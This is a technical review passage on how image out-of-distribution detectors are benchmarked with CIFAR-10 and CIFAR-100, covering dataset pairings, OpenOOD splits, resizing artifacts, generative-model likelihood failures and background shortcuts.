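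These results call for caution because they come from a single-author preprint, and its 52 settings use only four networks, so they are far from independent. The original Tobacco leak is also a borderline case for the published test. The fingerprint detected it in only two of five runs when computed from the network's ordinary features. It was unmistakable only in the features used by the detector Balachandran had been testing, which record how the network's output changes when parts of it are switched off. Removing the suspect class from the fit set and scoring again takes little more work than the fingerprint and, on the evidence so far, is more reliable.

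## CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against other image datasets

With a class hold-out split, researchers have to train a new network for each choice of unknown classes. With cross-dataset pairs, they train one ordinary classifier on all of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and can test it against any number of other datasets.

CIFAR became the usual ID data largely for practical reasons. Its images are real colour photographs, in which objects vary in size, pose and background, but at 32 × 32 pixels they are small enough that a researcher can train a network several times. Zhang and colleagues report how much each result varies between random seeds on CIFAR, but give one figure per method on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The two CIFAR sets also form a ready-made pair, because they have different classes but the same size, format and source.

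Each of the usual partners differs from CIFAR in its own way:

| OOD partner | What it shows | Test images | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | House numbers | 26,032 | Colour photographs without CIFAR's kinds of objects |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 5,640 | Images with no main object at all |
| Places365 | Many kinds of scenes | About 36,500 | Whole scenes, which may contain objects |
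| LSUN | Ten kinds of scenes, such as bedrooms and churches | 10,000 | Scenes again, but less varied |
| TinyImageNet | Objects from 200 classes | 10,000 | New objects from a different source |
| The other CIFAR set | Objects from 10 or 100 classes | 10,000 | New objects from the same source |

The SVHN count comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which also uses SVHN as the ID dataset. Yang and colleagues give the counts for Textures and Places365 in the first version of OpenOOD.

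### The early test pairs

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel used photographs from SUN, which has 397 scene categories, and random noise as OOD images for CIFAR. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.95 on the scenes and 0.97 on the noise. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.88. The CIFAR-100 network's maximum softmax probability averaged 77% on noise but only 56% on the scenes.

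A year later, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant assembled a larger suite to test ODIN. They made two versions of TinyImageNet, one by cropping a random 32 × 32 patch from each image and one by shrinking the whole image to that size, and did the same with LSUN. They also shrank the 8,925 images of iSUN, a subset of SUN, and generated two sets of random noise.

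ODIN's headline result was a fall in FPR95 from 34.7% with the softmax baseline to 4.3%, using a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped TinyImageNet images. With a Wide ResNet on the same pair of datasets, FPR95 fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on shrunken TinyImageNet images, it fell from 82.2% to 44.3%.

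Much of ODIN's effect comes from dividing the logits by a large constant T, often 1,000, before the softmax. For K classes, the top probability is then approximately

s(x) ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T)

where z_max is the largest logit and z̄ is the average logit. The ranking of images therefore depends on how far the top logit stands above the average, and a close runner-up matters much less than before. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives a photograph of a dog a logit of 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes. It gives an unfamiliar image a logit of 5 for one class and 0 for the other nine. The ordinary softmax scores the dog at 0.73 and the unfamiliar image at 0.94, which is the wrong order. With T = 1,000 the scores are 0.1008 and 0.1005, so the dog now ranks higher.

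Liang and colleagues tuned T and the size of ODIN's small image changes separately for each OOD dataset. They set aside 1,000 images from the dataset and kept the values that gave the lowest FPR95 on them. They argue that the choice of tuning images hardly matters, but a deployed detector would have no such images to tune on. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reuses the suite and adds a test that uses one threshold for all the datasets, which is closer to real use.

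The suite was soon widely used, and its easier pairs stopped being informative. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) describes a method that trains two classifier heads to disagree on OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as ID and cropped LSUN images as OOD, it reached an AUROC of 0.999 and an FPR95 of 0.3%. In OpenOOD v1.5, the same method has an average AUROC of 0.747 on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100. The network, the extra training images and the test sets all differ between the two experiments, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them, but it shows that a near-perfect score on one pair doesn't guarantee similar results elsewhere.

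### How OpenOOD arranges the datasets

OpenOOD uses image content to divide the datasets it pairs with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into near-OOD and far-OOD groups. In version 1.5, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are near-OOD sets for each other, and TinyImageNet is a near-OOD set for both. The far-OOD sets for both are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. Zhang and colleagues reason that the near-OOD images show specific objects, as CIFAR's do, while the far-OOD images show digits, patterns or scenes. The score for each group is an unweighted average over its datasets, so the 5,640 Textures images count as much as the much larger Places365 set.

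The benchmark leaves out ODIN's shrunken copies of LSUN and TinyImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues criticise another library for keeping them despite their obvious resizing artifacts. Version 1.5 also removes 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with CIFAR's classes. The first version had separate TinyImageNet lists, with 1,207 images removed for CIFAR-10 and 2,502 for CIFAR-100.

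Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images for validation and the other 9,000 for testing. Their OOD validation set consists of 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes. Someone tuning ODIN would choose its settings on these 2,000 images and use the same settings for all six OOD test sets. The OOD validation and test classes don't overlap, but TinyImageNet is also one of the six test sets, so the chosen settings may suit it better than the other five.

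Zhang and colleagues built TIN-597 for methods that train on OOD images. It consists of the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in TinyImageNet, minus 203 that are related to CIFAR's classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, the OOD training and test classes overlapped, which they say "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

For the full-spectrum setting, Zhang and colleagues add covariate-shifted images of the known classes. These include photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, images in other styles, and photographs from a second round of collection. On ImageNet-1K, adding them lowers the near-OOD AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.760 to 0.608. The OpenOOD website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, has full-spectrum leaderboards for ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset, but none for CIFAR.

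Recent papers still follow this design. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses OpenOOD's data splits and trained networks. *GEODE* (2026) goes further and retrains the competing methods in OpenOOD's code, with three random seeds each. Retraining is useful because reproductions can differ a lot. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 0.927 for RotPred, a method that trains the classifier to predict image rotations as well as classes. *BootOOD* (2025) reports 0.866 for the same method, with a classifier that labeled only 80% of ID images correctly instead of 95%.

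### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

These are the average AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report for four detectors, all using a ResNet-18, a convolutional network of moderate size:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.793 |
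| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| RotPred | 0.927 | 0.966 | 0.764 | 0.884 |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN now scores below the baseline it clearly beat in 2017. Its settings are no longer tuned on images from each test dataset, and the network and most of the OOD datasets have also changed.

With CIFAR-10 as ID, all four detectors score two to five points higher on far-OOD images than on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the softmax score does worse on far-OOD images than on near-OOD images, as does ODIN, very slightly. RotPred has both the best far-OOD score and the worst near-OOD score on CIFAR-100, 12 points apart. This is plausibly because a network trained to recognize the usual orientation of animals and vehicles can't tell how a close-up of gravel has been rotated. An unknown animal usually has the same orientation as a known one, so the rotation task is less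 useful for detecting it.

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC makes the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD detection look smaller than it would be in use. In *BootOOD*'s comparison, the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.877 on near-OOD images and 0.910 on far-OOD images, but its FPR95 is 53.5% on near-OOD and 31.4% on far-OOD. In the same comparison, the Mahalanobis distance and the largest logit both have a near-OOD AUROC of about 0.87, but their near-OOD FPR95s are 46% and 68%, respectively.

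The averages also don't show how results differ between datasets within each group. *RankOOD* (2025) lists the AUROCs for CIFAR-100 by OOD dataset. In the table below, the energy score is log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), which is high when at least one logit is high. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give flat, uncertain predictions on a set of outside images, here TIN-597.

| OOD dataset | Group | Energy score | ODIN | Outlier exposure |
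|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.791 | 0.782 | 0.767 |
| TinyImageNet | Near | 0.828 | 0.816 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | Far | 0.792 | 0.838 | 0.807 |
| SVHN | Far | 0.820 | 0.745 | 0.844 |
| Textures | Far | 0.784 | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| Places365 | Far | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.784 |

For the energy score, all six datasets are about equally hard, so the division into near and far predicts almost nothing about difficulty. Outlier exposure has a near-OOD average of 0.883, far above any detector in the previous table, but it averages a nearly perfect score on TinyImageNet with a score on CIFAR-10 that is lower than the energy score's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high average to the similarity between TIN-597 and TinyImageNet, which share no classes but both come from ImageNet. The classifier seems to have learned to recognise images of that kind, which didn't help it with new classes from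 CIFAR's own source.

### Recent results with and without outside pretraining

Among detectors without a large pretrained model, the clearest recent gains on CIFAR-100 are on digits and textures. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average far-OOD AUROC of 0.880 with a ResNet-18, compared with 0.798 for the energy score. The method scores 0.917 on SVHN and 0.925 on Textures, but only 0.797 on Places365, practically the same as the energy score on that dataset.

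*AOE* (2026) refines outlier exposure by changing the labels that the classifier learns for the outside images. Its better average in each case, alongside the original method:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 |
| *AOE* | 0.956 | 0.970 | 0.883 | 0.860 |

*AOE* lowers the near-OOD FPR95 to 17.4% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, almost all of the improvement is in the far-OOD score, and the near-OOD average does not change. Because half of that average comes from TinyImageNet and half from CIFAR-10, readers need the separate CIFAR-10 score to judge how well the method recognises new classes.

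Other detectors start from a model already trained on a much larger collection. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web. The detector compares each image with the names of the known classes and with "negative" texts that describe other things. Its AUROC is 1.000 when either CIFAR set is ID and MNIST is OOD. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC falls to 0.918, with an FPR95 of 37.3%. With the two swapped, the AUROC is 0.842 and the FPR95 is 60.1%.

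The opposite direction allows a direct comparison with detectors without such pretraining. CLIP raises the AUROC over the energy score by about 5 points for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and by about 21 points for CIFAR-100 against MNIST. These figures belong in a separate ranking because CLIP's training images may well have included the supposedly unknown classes. Even with this possible advantage, CLIP still has difficulty with CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

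### A change of domain or a new class

SVHN images show large digits in close-up, so they differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in subject, framing and probably typical edges and colours. Testing CIFAR-10 against SVHN therefore mostly shows whether a method can detect a change of domain. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share the same source and format, so a detector tested on that pair has to distinguish wolves from dogs and buses from trucks.

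Liang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these two abilities quite well. They divided CIFAR-100 at random into 80 known and 20 unknown classes and trained a DenseNet on the 80. ODIN lowered the network's FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7% against cropped TinyImageNet images, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared against the 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes, where the FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

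They also measured how different the datasets are with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares images pixel by pixel and ignores their classes. For two sets of images V and W, it is

MMD²(V, W) = average k(v, v′) + average k(w, w′) − 2 × average k(v, w)

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The function k is close to 1 for two images with similar pixels and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets the scale. The distance is large when images resemble others in their own set more than they resemble images in the other set. Detection tended to be easier when the distance was larger. The cropped images were generally farther from CIFAR-100 than the shrunken ones, and the 20 held-out classes were much closer to the 80 known classes than any other dataset. If a measure based only on pixels roughly predicts which pairs are easy, success on those pairs is weak evidence that a detector recognises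 new classes.

Failure on such a pair is more informative. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the energy score rates a house number as more in-distribution than a CIFAR-100 image 18% of the time, although a person would hardly ever confuse the two. The classifier learned only features that separate its 100 classes, and those features may not distinguish objects from digits.

### Why CIFAR-100 is the harder starting point

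Detection is much harder when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution (ID) set and CIFAR-10 is OOD than the other way around. The AUROC of the CLIP-based detector drops by almost 8 points. The near-OOD average for maximum softmax probability falls by a similar amount, though that average also includes TinyImageNet in both cases.

One cause is that the classifier is less accurate on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, and in OpenOOD v1.5 the standard ResNet-18 classifies 77.25% of its test images correctly, compared with 95.06% for CIFAR-10. Misclassified ID images tend to have low softmax scores, like OOD images. The FPR95 threshold may reject only 5% of the ID images. On CIFAR-10, that 5% could include every misclassified image. On CIFAR-100, almost 23% of the images are misclassified, so the detector has to accept at least 78% of those, even if it rejects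 no correctly classified images. A threshold low enough to accept them also accepts many OOD images.

The other cause is that a hundred classes cover more of the visual world than ten, so an unknown image is more likely to resemble one of them. Several CIFAR-10 classes have a close relative in CIFAR-100: dogs resemble wolves, cats resemble small leopards, and trucks resemble buses or pickup trucks. When CIFAR-10 is the known set instead, many of the unknown CIFAR-100 classes, such as apples, bottles and mountains, look like nothing in it.

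The CLIP result suggests that the choice of classes matters a good deal by itself. CLIP learned its features from captioned images, so CIFAR-100's small number of images per class is unlikely to explain why CLIP's AUROC drops.

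## Dataset pairs that differ in trivial ways

A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 on a cross-dataset pair can tell the two datasets apart, but the score doesn't show which differences the detector uses. The datasets differ in content, and usually also in sharpness, colour, framing and file compression. Any one of these differences can be enough for a near-perfect score.

Suppose a benchmark contains known animals photographed only at noon and unknown animals photographed only at dusk. Average brightness would be an excellent OOD score on this benchmark, but in use it would reject a known animal at dusk and accept an unknown one at noon. Testing on the benchmark wouldn't reveal these errors because it contains neither kind of image.

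### The argument for holding out classes

Ahmed and Courville (2020) argue in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* that a detector should respond to semantic shift but not to covariate shift, such as a different camera or compression artifacts. A detector can use either kind of shift to separate the two datasets in a pair, so one that relies mainly on camera differences can do well on the benchmark and badly in use.

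The task determines which changes matter. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a model that classifies scenes, but a model that recognises objects should still find the bed. Ahmed and Courville say that wanting the object model to be less certain in this case would amount to wanting a biased model. They conclude that an OOD test without a stated task is too broad to mean much.

To show how little the usual pairs demand, they fitted a mixture of three Gaussian distributions to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and used the resulting likelihood as a score. They tested it on the image sets that Liang and colleagues had assembled for ODIN, and measured average precision. This metric goes through the images from the most to the least suspicious:

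AP = Σ_k (R_k − R_{k−1}) × P_k

Here P_k is the precision after k images (the share of flagged images that are OOD), and R_k is the recall (the share of all OOD images flagged so far). If a detector flags an OOD image, then an ID image, then the only other OOD image, its average precision is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ ≈ 0.83. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of OOD images in the test set, which is about 0.5 if the two datasets are equally large.

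| OOD dataset for CIFAR-10 | Average precision of the pixel model |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.968 |
| TinyImageNet, shrunken | 0.990 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.581 |
| LSUN, shrunken | 0.998 |
| iSUN, shrunken | 0.992 |

The pixel model uses no information about objects, yet it fails on only one of the five datasets. Most of the cropped LSUN images were patches of nearly uniform colour and texture. For those, Ahmed and Courville tried an even simpler score, the total strength of the edges in an image, which had an average precision of about 0.875.

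They recommend holding out a class instead. A classifier trains on nine labeled CIFAR-10 classes, and the tenth serves as the unknown class. They repeat this for every class and do the same with STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the pixel model's average precision was 0.112, close to the 0.10 expected from guessing, so its earlier success did not come from telling classes apart.

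Many applications need finer distinctions. For example, a naturalist's app should refer a new species of spider to an expert instead of labeling it as a known one. Ahmed and Courville therefore also built five small benchmarks from ImageNet, each with 6 to 12 closely related classes, and held out each class in turn. The last column of the table gives the softmax score of a classifier that also learned to predict how far an image had been rotated.

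| Benchmark | Guessing | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN | Softmax, with rotation task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.100 | 0.349 | 0.366 | 0.402 |
| STL-10 | 0.100 | 0.211 | 0.223 | 0.244 |
| 12 hounds | 0.083 | 0.239 | 0.259 | 0.247 |
| 10 cars | 0.100 | 0.215 | 0.225 | 0.217 |
| 9 snakes | 0.111 | 0.186 | 0.192 | 0.202 |
| 6 spiders | 0.167 | 0.212 | 0.242 | 0.229 |
| 6 fungi | 0.167 | 0.426 | 0.446 | 0.442 |

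These figures can't be compared directly with the pixel model's 0.99, because unknown images are rare in the hold-out tests, which lowers average precision even for a good detector. Ahmed and Courville deliberately left out AUROC because it ignores this rarity, which they thought made it too optimistic. The softmax score reaches a respectable AUROC of 0.853 on OpenOOD's split of CIFAR-10 into six known and four held-out classes. A fairer comparison for the hold-out figures is with random guessing, which the detectors beat only slightly at finding unknown spiders and snakes.

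The rotation task helped most on CIFAR-10, where it raised the average precision for held-out cats from 0.381 to 0.531. Its gains on the ImageNet subsets were small, and several were within the variation between training runs. Ahmed and Courville also warn that raising a classifier's accuracy can make its detection worse. When they masked a random square near the centre of each training image, accuracy rose from 96.03% to 96.27% and average precision fell from 0.349 to 0.344. That fall is smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment shows only that accuracy can improve without detection improving.

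Holding out classes doesn't remove every shortcut, because the classes within one dataset still differ in typical colour and layout. A detector trained without images of ships might flag them as novel just by the amount of blue in the picture.

### Artifacts from resizing

Some differences between datasets come from mistakes in preparing the images. To shrink a photograph properly, a program averages neighbouring pixels before it discards any. If it skips the averaging, fine texture turns into jagged noise.

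A row of 16 brightness values from a patch of grass might be, in blocks of four, (20, 80, 90, 10), (90, 30, 10, 70), (10, 60, 80, 50) and (80, 20, 40, 60). Averaging each block gives 50, 50, 50, 50, which is how the patch would look from farther away. Keeping only the first value of each block gives 20, 90, 10, 80. These large jumps weren't visible in the scene at that scale, and a detector can learn to look for them.

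Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found such noise in the shrunken copies of LSUN and TinyImageNet that many papers had used as OOD images for CIFAR. They blame a faulty resizing operation. To test how much it gives away, they built a score from the total variation of an image, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ over neighbouring pixels i, j of (x_i − x_j)²

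s(x) = −|TV(x) − average TV of the training images|

In the grass example, the total variation is 0 after averaging and 70² + 80² + 70² = 16,200 after the careless shrinking. The score uses no neural network and only measures how close an image's smoothness is to that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

Tack and colleagues then made corrected datasets, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), with a standard resizing function. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ID. CSI, their method, learns to match altered copies of the same photograph while treating rotated copies as different images. SupCLR learns to group images by class.

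| Method | LSUN, faulty | LSUN (FIX) | TinyImageNet, faulty | ImageNet (FIX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 0.957 | 0.441 | 0.905 | 0.528 |
| Rotation prediction, no labels | 0.892 | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.832 |
| CSI, no labels | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.933 |
| Maximum softmax probability, with labels | 0.907 | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| SupCLR, with labels | 0.928 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.905 |
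| CSI, with labels | 0.963 | 0.921 | 0.962 | 0.924 |

The smoothness score beats a trained classifier's softmax score on the faulty copies but is no better than chance on the corrected ones. The learned detectors also perform worse on the corrected copies but stay well above chance, so their performance did not depend on the noise alone.

The artifacts affected some methods more than others. Rotation prediction lost more than 11 points on LSUN, while the softmax score lost about 3. Among the methods that use labels, CSI led SupCLR by 3.5 points on the faulty LSUN images but by only 0.5 on the corrected ones, which is within the variation between runs. Testing only on the faulty images would have suggested that CSI was a clear improvement.

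The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the corrected datasets also contain different images. Tack and colleagues took the images for ImageNet (FIX) from a set of 30 ImageNet classes, after removing four that overlap with CIFAR-10, whereas TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The corrected LSUN images come from LSUN's training set. These differences partly explain the changes in the learned detectors' scores, but the collapse of the smoothness score is much harder to explain this way.

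### House numbers that seem more probable than photographs

Trivial differences can also make a detector perform worse. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over images, so a natural way to detect OOD images is to reject those with low density. This method needs no labels, and for years researchers expected it to be safer than relying on a classifier's confidence.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it with Glow, a model that turns an image into simple random noise through reversible steps, so that its density can be calculated exactly. They report the result in bits per dimension:

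BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d

Here d is the number of values in an image, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A lower value means a higher density. These are the averages on test images:

| Training data | Test images of the same kind | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability densities to the house numbers of SVHN than to new CIFAR-10 images. The difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits over a whole image, which corresponds to a density about 2^3300 times higher. The whole distribution of SVHN densities was shifted upwards, so a few odd images don't account for the difference. PixelCNN, a variational autoencoder and an average of five Glow models also assigned higher densities to SVHN. A model trained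 on SVHN, however, did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10.

A case with a single number per image shows how this can happen. Let the model be a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log density is

log p(x) = −½ log(2π) − x²/2

Under a standard normal density, data with mean 0 and variance v have a mean log density of −0.919 − v/2, because the average of x² is v. For data from the training distribution, v = 1, which gives −1.42. Unfamiliar data with v = 0.25 get a higher value, −1.04, because they cluster more tightly around 0, where the density peaks.

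SVHN is related to CIFAR-10 in much the same way. The two have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so Nalisnick and colleagues describe SVHN as a dataset that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow, they approximate the difference in mean log density as

E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR-10[log p(x)] ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels, summed over all positions in the image. The α's depend on what the network has learned, and σ² is the variance of the noise distribution. Since squares can't be negative, further training would not reverse the sign. The approximation is crude, as Nalisnick and colleagues admit, but it also correctly predicts that moving an image's colours towards grey makes the image more probable.

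A point can have high density under a model and still be atypical of it. If 3,072 values come independently from a standard normal distribution, their distance from the origin is nearly always close to √3,072 ≈ 55. With variance 0.25, it would be about 28. The standard normal density is higher at 28 than at 55, but that distribution would practically never generate a point so close to the origin, because the region there has so little volume. This suggests rejecting images with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density.

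### Corrections for simple images and backgrounds

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) noticed across a dozen datasets that simpler-looking images had higher likelihoods. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters, clothing and house numbers, while random noise had the lowest.

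They checked this by starting with random noise and averaging it over larger and larger blocks until the whole image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step. They also measured each image's complexity as its file size after lossless compression, L(x), in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between L(x) and the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor.

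Their correction subtracts the model's bits per dimension from the compressor's. Written so that a higher score means more ID, it is

s(x) = L(x) − BPD(x)

Suppose a model needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a photograph of a horse and 2.4 for a house number, while a general-purpose compressor needs 4.5 and 2.6. By the model's bits alone, the house number looks more familiar because it needs fewer. Subtracting the model's bits from the compressor's gives corrected scores of 1.0 for the horse and 0.2 for the house number, so the horse now looks more familiar. The compressor can exploit the simplicity of any image, so the corrected score counts only what the model gained by training on similar images.

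The next table gives AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood column uses low likelihood as the sign that an image is OOD, the file-size column uses a large file size, and the two-sided column uses a likelihood far from the training average in either direction. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| OOD dataset | Likelihood | Compressed file size | Two-sided likelihood | Corrected score |
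|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.548 | 0.585 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |

The correction turns a very poor result on SVHN into a good one. But using file size alone and treating small files as OOD would do nearly as well, since reversing the file-size score raises its AUROC from 0.077 to 0.923. For this pair, the generative model adds little to a file compressor. It adds more on CelebA, where the file-size score doesn't work well in either direction.

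The improvement on CIFAR-100 is less impressive than it looks. Serrà and colleagues compared OOD test images with CIFAR-10's *training* images. By the same comparison, CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618, although they are not OOD. Much of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may therefore come from the difference between images the model was trained on and images it wasn't. With PixelCNN++, another generative model, the corrected score reached only 0.535 on CIFAR-100.

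The choice of compressor also affects the results. On SVHN, the corrected Glow score was 0.787 with PNG and 0.974 with JPEG2000. With Fashion-MNIST as ID and MNIST as OOD, it was 0.841 with PNG, 0.493 with JPEG2000 and 0.997 with FLIF. Serrà and colleagues call the score parameter-free, but it still requires choosing a compressor, and a bad choice can reduce the score to chance level.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a related explanation. They divide an input into a background part x_B and a part x_S that carries the meaning, and assume that the two are independent:

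p(x) = p(x_B) × p(x_S)

In an MNIST digit, most of the pixels are black background and easy to predict, so p(x_B) can dominate the product. To remove it, they train a second model, p₀, on copies of the training images in which they have replaced randomly chosen pixels, often 10% to 20% of them. This damages the shapes but leaves the general statistics of the background largely intact. The score is

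s(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. In the comparison that Serrà and colleagues compiled, this likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.997 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.912 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Their own correction, using Glow and FLIF, reached 0.998 and 0.950.

The two methods are similar because a compressor is also a kind of probability model, and both subtract what a less specialised model could have predicted. Ren and colleagues have to train their less specialised model and choose how many pixels to replace. They chose that number using other OOD images, such as CIFAR-10 images converted to grey for the SVHN test.

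Ren et al. (2019) first ran into this problem with DNA. They trained a model on sequences from known bacteria to detect bacteria from newly discovered classes. The model's likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626 because it depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a class is new. So a trivial statistic can mislead a detector even in a realistic test, not just when image datasets are oddly paired.

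### Familiar scenery and simple cues

Backgrounds can also mislead classifiers. A classifier learns whatever separates its training classes, which may be something that only appears alongside the object. Ahmed and Courville imagine a training set with only one kind of furry animal. The classifier can identify that animal by fur alone, and will then mistake any other furry animal for it, whatever its shape.

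Backgrounds can have the same effect. If nearly every ship in the training set is on water, the classifier may treat water as evidence of a ship and confidently label a dolphin as one. A far-OOD test that uses house numbers, for example, can't reveal this weakness, because both the objects and the backgrounds are unfamiliar. Testing for it requires unknown objects against familiar backgrounds. Ideally, the test also includes known objects against unfamiliar backgrounds, so that a detector can't succeed by judging the background alone.

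Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to prefer easily learned cues. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) illustrates it with a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea, where "dog" is a known class and "shark" is not. An ordinary classifier focused on the dog and gave a confidence of 52.9%. The paper's method, OCO, lowered this to 20.8%.

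OCO divides an image's features among several "slots", each of which predicts a class. It then checks whether the combination of predicted classes occurred in the training data, and uses a different score depending on the answer. With 200 ImageNet classes as ID, 54.9% of the ID test images gave a familiar combination of two or more classes, while 67.9% of the images from iNaturalist, a far-OOD collection of plants and animals, gave an unfamiliar combination.

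Dai and colleagues compared OCO with a rival method, OODD, using all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID. OCO's average AUROC was 2.1 points higher when both methods used one pretrained network and 0.7 points higher when both used another. In the full-spectrum setting, the gains were about 3.5 and 3.4 points. These gains are useful, but they don't establish that OCO works by overcoming simplicity bias, because OCO changes both the features and the scoring rule.

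The dog in the sea also shows a disagreement about what a detector is for. Dai and colleagues want an implausible combination of objects to reduce the model's confidence. For Ahmed and Courville, an object recogniser should identify a dog wherever it is, and it would be a fault if the sea made the model less confident. It is reasonable to flag this picture because of the shark, but a dog swimming alone would be a harder case for OCO.

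### What easy pairs are good for

The usual defence of easy pairs is that plainly unfamiliar inputs do occur. People send selfies to food classifiers, and a detector that accepts them is useless even if it separates wolves from dogs well. On this view, far-OOD datasets are a minimum test. Ahmed and Courville partly agree, granting that the existing benchmarks have some value as "very preliminary reliability certification" and for diagnosing odd failures.

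The likelihood results are the best evidence for this defence. On the hard pair, with CIFAR-100, Glow's uncorrected likelihood had an AUROC of 0.582, which could be mistaken for the score of a weak detector that needs more training. On the easy pair, with SVHN, its AUROC was 0.083, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, which shows that it was measuring the wrong thing.

However, a minimum test can only reject detectors, not rank those that pass, so a gain from 0.98 to 0.99 on a far-OOD set is weak evidence of progress. This limits what we can learn from much of the literature, because most of the OOD datasets in earlier papers would count as far-OOD in Zhang and colleagues' grouping.

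A detector can also pass a test for the wrong reason. The two-sided likelihood score does very well on MNIST and fairly well on SVHN but slightly worse than chance on CelebA, so it would have passed a test made up only of very simple images. A useful minimum test therefore needs unfamiliar images that are as smooth and complex as the known ones, along with very simple and very noisy ones. It also needs covariate-shifted ID images, as in the full-spectrum setting.

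The defence doesn't justify still using the faulty copies of LSUN and TinyImageNet. Accepting those images is still a failure, but a detector may reject them only because of their jagged pixels. The corrected versions are just as far from CIFAR-10 in content and don't have the jagged pixels.

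## Known classes inside the out-of-distribution test images

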